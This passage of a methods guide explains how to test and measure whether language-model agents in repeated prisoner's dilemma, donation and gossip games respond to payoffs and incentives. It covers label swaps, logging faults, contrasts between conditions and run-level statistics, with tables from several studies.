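Training text contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may repeat a familiar conclusion without consulting the payoffs in the prompt. For example, it may defect in round 1 and cite the backward induction theorem that rational players defect throughout a game of known length. That theorem does not apply against the robot. In a ten-round game with a temptation payoff of 120, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 795 points, while defecting from the start earns 390.

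Experimenters usually give the actions neutral labels, such as Pal and colleagues' L and R, to make the game harder to recognise. They should also vary which label comes first, in case the model prefers one. Neutral labels alone do not hide the game, however, because payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are nearly as recognisable as the word "defect".

Swapping the labels is a stronger test. The prompt labels keeping the unit "cooperate" and giving it away "defect", with the payoffs stated as before. A model will swap its answers if it follows the payoffs, but not if it follows the words. Some models may take the odd wording for a typing error, so the test should include a quiz question on the payoffs.

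The third method keeps the labels and changes the payoffs so that a different choice is best. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) combined this with renaming. Models played 16 rounds with either prisoner's dilemma payoffs (6, 4, 2 and 1) or stag hunt payoffs, where mutual cooperation earns 6 each and defecting against a cooperator earns 4. The study tested each set of payoffs with the prisoner's dilemma labels and with the stag hunt labels.

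The table shows points per player when a model played another instance of itself, averaged over all nine pairings of three prompting styles. Mutual defection earns 32 points in every version. Mutual cooperation earns 64 with the dilemma's payoffs and 96 with the stag hunt's.

| Model | Dilemma payoffs, dilemma labels | Dilemma payoffs, stag hunt labels | Stag hunt payoffs, dilemma labels | Stag hunt payoffs, stag hunt labels |
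|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 37 | 35 | 72 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 42 | 38 | 57 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |

In both games, Mistral scored higher when the labels matched the payoffs, which suggests that it relied partly on the labels. With thinking switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly cooperated in the stag hunt, whatever the labels. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to mutual defection even in the stag hunt, where neither player gains by defecting if the other cooperates. The word "defect" cannot be the cause, because the model did the same when the safe action was called hunting a hare. A better explanation is that it was avoiding risk or predicting that its partner would defect.

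Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama cooperated with copies of themselves in all four versions, so this comparison cannot show whether they took the payoffs into account. In the standard dilemma, they did stop cooperating with a script that always defected.

The second and last columns here are swapped from the published results because the published headings must be the wrong way round. With the dilemma's payoffs, two players can earn at most 8 points a round between them, or 64 each over the game, but the published table for renamed actions with those payoffs gives both players 96. With the headings corrected, Mistral came closer to full cooperation when labels and payoffs both changed than when either changed alone, which does not fit Georgousis and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle most when both change together.

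### Cues without content

A prompt can also contain a cue that encourages cooperation without giving the agent a reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested such a cue in a single-round prisoner's dilemma by telling models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and most of the shift to cooperation came below 80 per cent.

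There is a respectable argument for this. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. Philosophers disagree whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice does not cause the partner's. The argument also requires a score that helps predict the partner's choice.

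The researchers therefore varied the stated source of the score, which could be a test of decision theory, a personality test, coin tosses or die rolls. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was, but cooperation barely depended on it. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on pure chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted those scores, though they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, so its results couldn't show whether the source mattered. Some models also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.

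In the version that did not explain the score, the models usually justified their choices by their own payoff and rarely by the common good, so kindness is a poor description of this behaviour. They seem to have based a self-interested argument on a number that could not support it.

Any study that adds a score, badge or rating should also run a version in which the same cue is random and the agents are told so. Only the difference between the two versions measures what the information contributes. For gossip, the equivalent control is a message that nobody reads.

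### When the software makes the choice

None of these controls helps if the recorded move did not come from the model. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's own study of 1,855 games among seven models, some replies were empty because of a limit of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning before they answered. The software filled in the missing moves, and the logs did not distinguish them from real choices.

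Kimi K2 Thinking was the worst affected. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 1,498 of its 1,920 replies were empty, and the software recorded each of them as a defection, which made the model look uncooperative. In a bluffing game, where players could claim a higher number than they held, the software filled in empty replies with the lowest claim, so the model seemed never to bluff. In an auction, it filled in the bid that theory recommends, so the model seemed perfectly rational.

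The counts for rounds 11 to 15 show how empty replies affected overall cooperation. Of 4,000 decisions, 603 were empty replies, and about 3,040 of the remaining 3,397 were cooperative.

| Rounds | Empty replies | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation among actual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 82 of 1,600 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 11–15 | 603 of 4,000 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

The recorded cooperation rate fell by almost 14 points, while the rate among actual replies fell by 5. Most of the apparent decline came from replies going missing more often as the game went on. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this for agents defecting as the end approached.

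Dropping the empty replies only partly fixes the problem, because the remaining answers may come from easier situations where the model needed less reasoning. If all 603 missing choices had been cooperative, the late cooperation rate would have been 91 per cent, and if none had been, 76 per cent. For Kimi K2 alone, the two rates would differ by 78 percentage points, which is why Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew its results. The false moves also affected Kimi K2's opponents, who saw defections that no model had chosen and may have retaliated. An experimenter should therefore exclude every decision by either player after the first false move in a game.

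The other errors needed different checks.

| First published result | What went wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically | The software stored empty replies as defections | Log the raw reply and why it ended, and count empty and cut-off replies by model and round |
| Bluffing came within 4% of the rate that theory predicts | Empty replies counted as honest claims, and the prediction used payoffs that the game did not have | Recalculate on actual replies, and derive the prediction from the payoffs in the code |
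| Rewording the prompt eliminated bluffing | The analysis looked for a field that the logs lacked and reported zero | Print the number of observations beside every rate, and never turn "no data" into 0 |
| Steady cooperation departed from equilibrium | Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round | Derive the prediction from the prompt that the agents received |

The second row shows that a result can agree with theory by accident. The predicted bluffing rate was 34 per cent and the recorded rate was 34.4 per cent, but both figures were wrong, because of two unrelated faults. The correct prediction for that measure was 67 per cent, and the actual replies gave a rate of 51.5 per cent.

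The third reversed a finding. With the correct data, rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8 per cent to about 66 per cent and left Claude Haiku 4.5's near 59 per cent.

In the last case, the first paper described a game of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with a known maximum. A quiz question about the ending would have exposed the mismatch, because the prompt didn't contain the answer.

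Software can also misread replies that are not empty. In the auction, when the software could not read an answer in the expected format, it sometimes took the first number in the text as the bid. A similar rule that took the first action mentioned could record "cooperating would earn 3, but I defect" as cooperation. Georgousis and colleagues asked the model again whenever a reply contained more than one action, and counted invalid replies as failures. This is better than assigning a default move, provided the log includes the first attempt.

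Before paying to run any model, an experimenter can run three dummy agents through the whole program. One always gives, one always keeps and one returns no response. The final analysis should show a giving rate of 100 per cent for the first, 0 per cent for the second and "no data" for the third.

### Checks to run before interpreting a cooperation rate

The order matters, because a failure at one step makes the later ones uninterpretable.

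1. Run the three dummy agents from the first prompt to the final table.
2. Read one complete prompt from each condition, exactly as the model received it. Write down the payoffs, the ending and who learns what, and derive the prediction from those notes.
3. Run a small pilot and compare every recorded move with the raw reply. If replies are empty or cut off, raise the token limit and start again.
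4. Recalculate the payoffs from the moves, and confirm that no player or pair earned more than the rules allow.
5. Put the quiz to copies of the agents at several points in the game. Rewrite unclear instructions until the answers are right, without looking at the cooperation rate.
6. Run a harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, and then the robot test on both sides of its threshold.
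7. Repeat the main conditions with neutral labels and unfamiliar payoffs, then with swapped labels.
8. Replace each score, rating or message with an uninformative version.
9. Run the full experiment, repeat steps 3 and 4 on all of its data, and publish the number of valid decisions beside each rate.

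## Measuring the response to incentives

Once an experiment has passed these checks, each condition gives one dependable number:

cooperation rate = cooperative decisions ÷ valid decisions

A single cooperation rate cannot show why agents cooperate, so the useful measures compare rates from different conditions. The design that varies the horizon and gossip gives four rates, labelled as follows.

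| | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | KN | KG |
| Open end | ON | OG |

Only OG comes from a condition in which a self-interested donor can expect to gain by giving.

### Contrasts between conditions

Over-cooperation is the cooperation rate in each of the other three conditions, KN, KG and ON. It is better to report the three rates separately than to average them, because an average of 18 per cent could mean a little giving in every condition or a lot in one. The rates are also not equally strong evidence of over-cooperation. When the end is known, early gifts can still benefit the donor if later donors reward them, and in a small group a refusal can hurt the donor later even without gossip.

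Three differences measure the response to incentives:

horizon contrast = OG − KG

gossip contrast = OG − ON

interaction = (OG − ON) − (KG − KN)

The horizon contrast removes the incentive to cooperate by announcing the last round, and the gossip contrast removes it by keeping the donor's conduct private. An agent that follows incentives should respond to both, so the smaller of the two contrasts is the better measure of whether it does.

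The interaction compares the effect of gossip when the end is open with its effect when the end is known. If agents give more under gossip only because they are polite, politeness should raise OG − ON and KG − KN equally and so cancel out. The interaction also equals (OG − KG) − (ON − KN), so it cancels any effect of open-ended wording that is unrelated to reputation. For an agent that always gives in OG and never elsewhere, all three measures are 100 points.

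*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses similar algebra to study prompt format. For example, it measures how much cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma changes when the prompt presents the same history as a narrative instead of a table. It then compares the size of that effect when a model plays against fixed scripts and when two copies of a model play each other. The formulas take absolute values, which suits a study of format but not one of incentives. A measure of incentive response must distinguish an agent that gives more when giving does not benefit it from one that gives less.

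The format contrast is still a good standard for judging other contrasts. If rewriting the history as a narrative changes cooperation by 15 points, a horizon contrast of 10 points is weak evidence that the agents understood the horizon.

### Eight models in four conditions

The table applies these formulas to the donation game of Zhu and colleagues. Rates are in per cent and contrasts in points.

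| Model | OG | ON | KG | KN | Horizon contrast | Gossip contrast | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 | 52 |
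| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 40 | 94 | 40 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 36 | 96 | 23 (unreliable) | 3 | 63 | Unknown |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner matches the ideal pattern exactly, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat come close.

Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B have lower contrasts for a different reason. They never gave when giving could not benefit them, but they also refused in about three out of ten turns when it could. A contrast can't exceed OG, so pessimism about other agents lowers it just as over-cooperation does. Dividing the horizon contrast by OG separates the two by giving the share of an agent's cooperation that disappears when the end is known. This share is 100 per cent for Kimi-K2, 43 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini. The ratio is unstable when OG is small, so it should accompany the rates rather than replace them.

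A study that varied only gossip would show the same result, 94 points, for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat. They differ in the known-end condition, where Llama still gave in 54 per cent of its turns. It may have been responding to the prospect of being gossiped about, or it may have expected later donors to reward a good reputation until near the end. Cooperation rates by round would help distinguish these explanations, since under the second, giving should decline as the last round approaches.

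GPT-4o Mini's results show why one contrast is not enough. The model kept nearly all of its response to gossip when a known end removed the strategic reason for it, still giving 96 per cent of the time. Taken alone, its gossip contrast of 63 points would look like a strong response to reputation.

### A row that fails an arithmetic check

GPT-4o Mini's rate of 23 per cent with a known end and no gossip is probably not from the donation game at all. Each gift adds 4 units in total, and two agents take part in each round, so the mean reward per agent per round must be

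4 × cooperation rate ÷ 2 = 2 × cooperation rate.

The other rows fit this rule to within rounding. With gossip and a known end, for instance, Llama's rate of 0.54 corresponds to a mean reward of 1.08. GPT-4o Mini's rate of 0.23 should correspond to about 0.46, but the published reward is 0.90.

That reward would be correct in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, where both agents can give in the same round and the mean reward is four times the cooperation rate. The row for GPT-4o Mini in that game, under the same condition, has the same five results and five standard errors. Somebody most likely copied it into the wrong table.

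The remaining seven models gave nothing in this condition in either game, so their rows are the same in both tables whether or not the whole table was copied. Their zeros are plausible, because most of them also gave nothing or almost nothing when only one of the two incentives was missing. If a model's true rate were above zero, its interaction would be higher than the table shows, but so would its over-cooperation.

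For GPT-4o Mini, the interaction is 99 − 36 − 96 + KN, or KN − 33. Because KN could be anything from 0 to 100, the interaction could be anywhere from −33 to 67 points. If, without gossip, the model gave no more often with a known end than with an open one, KN is at most 36 and the interaction is at most 3 points. The horizon contrast of 3 points doesn't use KN, the doubtful cell, and supports the same conclusion.

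### The same models in other games

The prisoner's dilemma version has usable figures for GPT-4o Mini in all four conditions. It cooperated 95 per cent of the time in OG, 91 in ON, 84 in KG and 23 in KN. Gossip raised its cooperation by 4 points where reputation could benefit an agent and by 61 points where it could not, so the interaction was −57 points.

A ceiling effect accounts for part of that negative figure. The model's rate without gossip was already 91 per cent, so gossip could raise it by at most 9 points, and the contrast could not have revealed much sensitivity even if the model had it. An experimenter who finds rates this high can raise the cost of giving. With a cost of 4, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is still an equilibrium under gossip, but a model has more reason to refuse when giving cannot bring a return.

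Zhu and colleagues also ran open-ended versions of an investment game and a market, with and without gossip. The table compares the two conditions in all four settings. The measure for the investment game is the share of their holdings that investors entrusted to others, and the measure for the market is the share of high-quality products.

| Model | Donation game | Prisoner's dilemma | Investment game | Market sellers |
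|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 70 | 88 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 95 | 32 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 68 | 22 | 54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 17 | 5 | 80 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73 | 70 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 49 | 14 | 47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 63 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52 | 18 | −1 | 35 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner has a large contrast in every column. Kimi-K2 responded strongly to gossip in three settings and never invested anything in the fourth, and o4-mini's sellers supplied mostly good products whether or not buyers could review them. A general claim about a model therefore needs contrasts from several games. The investment game and the market also have no published known-end condition, so we can't tell how much of their contrasts would remain once agents no longer benefited from a good reputation.

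### Cooperation in the last round

The prediction for a self-interested agent is firmest in the last round, which therefore needs measures of its own:

last-round cooperation = cooperative decisions in the last round ÷ valid decisions in the last round

endgame effect = last-round cooperation − cooperation in the round before

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, calculated both measures for 25 models in ten-round games whose length the prompt stated. The table shows five of these models. Its last two columns give the cooperation rates after the partner had just cooperated and after the partner had just defected. All figures are percentages except the endgame effect, which is in percentage points.

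| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Endgame effect | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | +1.4 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | −28.8 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | −54.1 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | −45.6 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

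The endgame effect is close to zero for both Claude Opus 4.6, which kept cooperating, and GPT-5 Nano, which hardly ever cooperated. A report has to include the last-round cooperation rate alongside the effect to distinguish the two models.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 56.9 per cent in round 10 may also reflect its opponents' behaviour rather than indecision. Its opponents were scripts, some of which always defect, and it rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected. If 59 per cent of the scripts had cooperated in round 9, its usual responses to cooperation and defection would produce a rate of about 57 per cent in round 10. It would have cooperated more often if the scripts had cooperated more. A more informative measure would count only the games in which the partner cooperated in round 9. In those games, Claude Opus 4.6 may have cooperated nearly every time.

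Affonso reads such persistence as a sign that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may have failed to apply backward induction. That failure would not explain cooperation in the last round well, because a model needs no induction to see that defecting there earns more points. A better alternative explanation is that the models' objective was unclear. Affonso planned versions with different goals but did not run them at scale, so the results cannot show whether Claude would still cooperate in round 10 if the prompt told it to care only about its own points.

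A model can also respond to the horizon without defecting at the end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the 32-billion-parameter model's horizon contrast was between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens, depending on sampling randomness, but the model did not show the last-round defection that self-interest predicts. Measuring only the horizon contrast would have overstated its strategic reasoning.

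*SODE* adds a measure of when cooperation breaks down. The measure is the first round in which an agent defects against a given partner, or one more than the number of rounds if it never does. In a ten-round game, a value of 10 means the agent defected only in the last round, and 11 means it never defected. A low value is harder to interpret because the agent may have been retaliating. Counting only first defections against partners that have not yet defected removes most of this ambiguity.

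### The slope across a threshold

In a sweep of continuation probabilities or discount factors, the simplest measure is a jump:

jump = cooperation rate above the threshold − cooperation rate below it

In the discount sweep by Zhu and colleagues, raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 changed the result by 100 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, 21 for Kimi-K2 and −1 for GPT-4o Mini. Kimi-K2's horizon contrast was larger, at 73 points.

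An experimenter who tests more than two continuation probabilities can check whether the change in cooperation occurs at the threshold where cooperating becomes worthwhile. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a model cooperates 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time at continuation probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cooperation rises by 20 points across the threshold, but it rises by the same amount at every other step. The results show that the model responds to the continuation probability, but nothing suggests that it responds to the threshold.

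A fitted curve can also separate sensitivity to incentives from generosity. Let Δ be the donor's expected gain from giving instead of refusing, and p its probability of giving. A standard model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + λΔ.

The slope λ measures how strongly the agent responds to its own payoff. The constant a measures how inclined it is to give when giving would not change that payoff.

In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, for example, scripted donors might withhold one future gift after a refusal, so that Δ = γb − c. Δ is then −0.5 at a discount factor of 0.1 and 1.5 at a discount factor of 0.5. If model X gives 20 per cent of the time at the first and 95 per cent at the second, its slope is 2.17, and it would give 42 per cent of the time at Δ = 0. If model Y gives 80 and 95 per cent of the time, its slope is 0.78, and it would give 86 per cent of the time at Δ = 0. Y is more generous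 and less sensitive to incentives, although both models give equally often at Δ = 1.5, where giving earns more than refusing.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun fit this curve without the constant. Their version always predicts a 50 per cent chance of cooperating at Δ = 0, and a lower chance when cooperating is costly, so it can only represent a generous agent as one that chooses almost at random. They also warn that λ depends on the payoff scale. If model X behaved the same way with payoffs ten times as large, its slope would fall from 2.17 to 0.22. Expressing Δ as a multiple of the cost of giving prevents this.

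The curve's slope is infinite for the clearest results, where a model gives 0 per cent of the time below the threshold and 100 per cent above it, so it is safer to report the simple jump in how often the model gives.

### Telling cooperators from defectors

Incentives under gossip depend on agents treating good and bad reputations differently. Affonso's reciprocity index measures this for the partner's last move:

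discrimination = cooperation rate after the partner cooperated − cooperation rate after the partner defected

The table above gives a difference of 88.3 percentage points between the cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection for Claude Opus 4.6, and 74.7 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is negative for Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection.

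An agent may reward cooperators because that brings future cooperation or because it prefers to be kind to those who are kind, so a high discrimination score does not show that it is pursuing its own payoff. Claude Opus 4.6 discriminated more sharply than Gemini 3 Pro but kept cooperating in the last round, while Gemini stopped completely. Measuring discrimination again in a round that the agent knows is the last separates the two motives, because only the preference still gives it a reason to reward cooperators.

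The index can be high even for an agent that ignores its partner. For example, an agent playing against a tit-for-tat script might cooperate in rounds 1 to 5 and defect in rounds 6 to 10, regardless of what the script does. The script would then cooperate through round 6 and defect from round 7. The agent would cooperate in four of the six rounds that follow cooperation by the script, and in none of the three that follow defection. Its discrimination score would be 67 points, which would make it a "grudge-holder" under Affonso's cut-offs.

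The problem arises because the partner's moves depend on the agent's. Experimenters can avoid it by using partners that follow a random sequence, or by giving the agent prepared histories that differ only in the partner's last move. In a gossip game, they can give a donor the same log twice and change only the reports about the current recipient. Zhu and colleagues found that agents cooperated less with a constant defector as it interacted more often with the group. Comparing this with the giving rate towards other recipients in the same rounds would show how much of the fall was discrimination against the defector and how much was a general decline.

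### What the Gini coefficient, image score and payoffs miss

Zhu and colleagues report the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns as a measure of inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by the total return:

Gini = Σ|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2n ΣGᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is agent i's discounted return and n is the number of agents. When everyone defects, every return is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which the tables report as a Gini coefficient of 0. They also report 0 when everyone cooperates at a discount factor of 0.99. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner therefore has a coefficient of 0 in all four conditions, although its behaviour changed completely between them. A few gifts can raise the coefficient sharply. With gossip and a known end, o4-mini gave in 2 per cent of its turns and had a coefficient of 0.78.

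Payoffs can also be unequal when every agent cooperates. At a discount factor of 0.1, every GPT-4o Mini agent always gave, but the coefficient was 0.70. The inequality came from the order of play, since agents that started as recipients earned about 4.95 each and those that started as donors lost about 0.5.

When some returns are negative, the Gini coefficient can become meaningless. Two agents with returns of 2 and −1.9 have a coefficient of 19.5. If the second return falls to −2.1, the total becomes negative and the coefficient is −20.5. A small negative total probably explains the published figure of −9.88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at a discount factor of 0.1. The standard error of that figure is 10.36, about what a single extreme run among five would produce.

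The image score is the number of gifts minus the number of refusals. An agent with n decisions and cooperation rate p scores n(2p − 1). Each agent in this game makes four decisions, so the score is 8p − 4, which is the cooperation rate on another scale. The score becomes misleading if agents make different numbers of decisions, since one gift out of one and ten gifts out of nineteen both score 1. It also doesn't measure reputation in a gossip experiment, because it counts what donors did and not what witnesses reported. The share of favourable reports about each donor would measure reputation better.

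Payoffs have a more basic limitation. Tewolde and colleagues rescale them so that different games can be compared:

normalised payoff = (payoff − payoff if all defect) ÷ (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

The average over a group is a good measure of its welfare, but it can hide differences between the agents. In one prisoner's dilemma, a pair in which one agent always cooperates and the other always defects averages 0.5, as does a pair in which both cooperate half the time.

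A single model's score depends on which models it plays against. In that game, a lone cooperator scores −1 and the partner that exploits it scores 2. This is why GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated without a supporting mechanism, had the lowest score there, −0.132, while GPT-5.2 had the highest, 0.143. Under binding contracts, which let agents pay one another, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138. These scores do not measure what a model was trying to achieve.

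When copies of the same model play one another, over-cooperation looks successful, as it did in the discount sweep. When agents could gossip and knew when the game would end, GPT-4o Mini's agents earned an average discounted return of 14.83, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's earned nothing.

### A minimum set to report

A study of incentive alignment should publish at least the measures below for every model, each with its number of valid decisions and an uncertainty interval. For three models, the table gives the values that can be derived from the results Zhu and colleagues published.

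| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation where it can pay (OG) | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Over-cooperation without gossip, open end (ON) | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Over-cooperation with gossip, known end (KG) | 0% | 54% | 96% |
| Over-cooperation with neither incentive (KN) | 0% | 0% | Unreliable |
| Smaller of the horizon and gossip contrasts | 100 points | 40 points | 3 points |
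| Interaction | 100 points | 40 points | Unknown |
| Last-round cooperation, with gossip | 0% | Not published | Not published |
| Jump across the threshold | 100 points | 70 points | −1 point |
| Discrimination between good and bad reputations | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Most of the gaps could be filled without a new experiment. Anyone with the original logs could calculate last-round cooperation for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o Mini, and could recover GPT-4o Mini's missing rate if the donation game was run in that condition. They could also measure discrimination in the runs with a constant defector by comparing how often agents gave to the defector with how often they gave to everyone else.

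## Deciding how much the data can support

A difference between two cooperation rates means little unless it is larger than chance would produce. To judge that, an experimenter has to decide what counts as one observation. There are usually far fewer observations than decisions in the log.

### Why 180 decisions are not 180 observations

In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, each run contains 36 donor decisions, so five runs give 180. The decisions within a run are not independent, because every donor reads the same gossip log and a few early moves can change the course of the whole run.

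Treating every decision as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty, as the published standard errors show. Kimi-K2 gave in on 73 per cent of its 180 turns. If those decisions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.73 × 0.27 / 180), or 0.033. The standard error across runs is 0.16, nearly five times as large and about what eight independent decisions would give. For the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1, whose runs all ended close to 94 per cent, the two methods give almost the same result (0.018 assuming independence and 0.02 across runs). An experimenter can't know in advance which case applies, so the safe approach is to calculate one rate per run and work only with those rates.

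Runs can also be less independent than they look. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the same prompt nearly always gets the same reply and repeating it adds little information. Their runs still differ because the software draws new pairings, but a donor in the first round has no history to read, so the model gets almost the same question in all five runs, with different names in it. A standard error of zero in such a design shows mainly that the procedure is repeatable. Affonso used a temperature of 1, drew the two action labels for each game from six pairs of letters, and shuffled the order of the options. The interval for a claim about a model, rather than about one prompt, should include this kind of variation.

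The number of runs is worth checking too. Zhu and colleagues report five throughout, but some of their figures are possible with four runs and not with five. At a discount factor of 0.1, o4-mini's average image score (gifts minus refusals) is −3.94. With nine agents, one gift across four runs gives that average, but across five runs one gift gives −3.96 and two give −3.91. Qwen3-235B's standard error of 0.24 is also too large for five runs, since five rates between 0 and 1 that average 0.69 can't have a standard error above 0.23.

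### An interval that runs past 1

The usual 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. With five runs the multiple is 2.78, so Kimi-K2's rate is 0.73 ± 0.44, or 0.29 to 1.17, even though no rate can exceed 1. The formula assumes that errors are symmetric, which they are not when several runs have already scored the maximum of 1, and cutting the interval off at 1 does not correct that.

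One alternative is to resample the runs. Suppose five runs had rates of 100, 100, 90, 55 and 20 per cent, invented figures with the same mean and standard error as Kimi-K2's. A computer draws five runs from this list, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the averages forms the interval, here 43 to 98 per cent. This interval cannot extend below 0 or above 100 per cent, but with so few runs it tends to be too narrow, because resampling uses only the rates that occurred in those five runs. I would trust it from about 20 runs. With fewer, readers learn more from the individual run rates than from any interval.

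The usual formula for uncertainty doesn't work when all five runs score zero. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave when the end was known, so its standard error is 0 and the formula returns 0 ± 0. If a share p of all runs would contain some giving, the chance of seeing none in five runs is (1 − p)⁵, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches 0.45. Five zeros are therefore compatible with giving in up to 45 per cent of runs, and ruling out more than 5 per cent would take 59 runs with no giving. Treating the 180 decisions as independent would put the limit at under 2 per cent.

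Pooling runs from related conditions can narrow the estimate. The same model also never gave without gossip or at a discount factor of 0.1. If the question is how often it gives when giving cannot benefit it, these runs bring the total to 15 and lower the upper limit on that rate to 18 per cent.

### Three sampling plans

| Study | Sampling plan | Natural unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Five runs per condition | The run | Wide intervals whenever runs diverge |
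| Tewolde and colleagues | Three repeats per combination, over 50,000 decisions in all | The game, for averages over games | Little can be said about a single match-up |
| Pal and colleagues | 50 calls per situation, about 40,000 in all | The call | Precise about one wording only |

Pal and colleagues' calls share no history, so exact methods for yes-or-no outcomes apply. When a model cooperated in all 50 calls, its true rate for that prompt is probably at least 94 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41 of 50 calls in the first round, so its true rate is probably between roughly 69 and 90 per cent. However, Pal and colleagues chose settings that make replies nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a reworded prompt.

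Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats may not give significant results for any single combination, and they rely on aggregates. For fixed partners they report an average payoff of 0.587 ± 0.141, on a scale where 1 is full cooperation. Treating the averages for the four dilemmas (0.77, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.89) as four observations gives that margin. It reflects how much the games differ, so running each match-up a hundred times would hardly shrink it.

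The result for changing partners with simple records is 0.321 ± 0.138, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Yet fixed partners did better in every game, by 36, 16, 32 and 22 points. The average difference is 26.5 points with a standard error of 4.6, which gives an interval of 12 to 41. Comparing the conditions within each game removes the variation caused by some games being harder than others. If both conditions use the same list of pairings and game lengths, the experimenter can also subtract run by run, which often gives a much more precise estimate of the difference.

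### How many runs a contrast of 0.2 needs

Let d be the contrast to detect, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations between runs in the two conditions. The number of runs per condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d².

The constant gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real contrast, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. The table assumes the same spread in both conditions.

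| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per condition, contrast of 0.2 | Runs per condition, contrast of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.36 | 51 | 203 |
| 0.50 | 98 | 392 |

Kimi-K2's spread is 0.16 × √5, or 0.36, so it needs about 51 runs per condition. If the model never gives anything in the comparison condition, s₂ is zero and half as many runs are enough. The smallest entry is too low because four runs are too few to estimate the spread, so I would add two or three more.

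With five runs per condition and a spread as large as Kimi-K2's, an experiment cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than 64 points. Some published ablations report smaller differences. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hint about equilibrium, Kimi-K2's giving in the donation game fell from 73 to 46 per cent, but the interval for that drop is 27 ± 58 points, which includes zero. The drop in the prisoner's dilemma, from 70 to 14 per cent, has an interval of 56 ± 37 points, so it is probably real.

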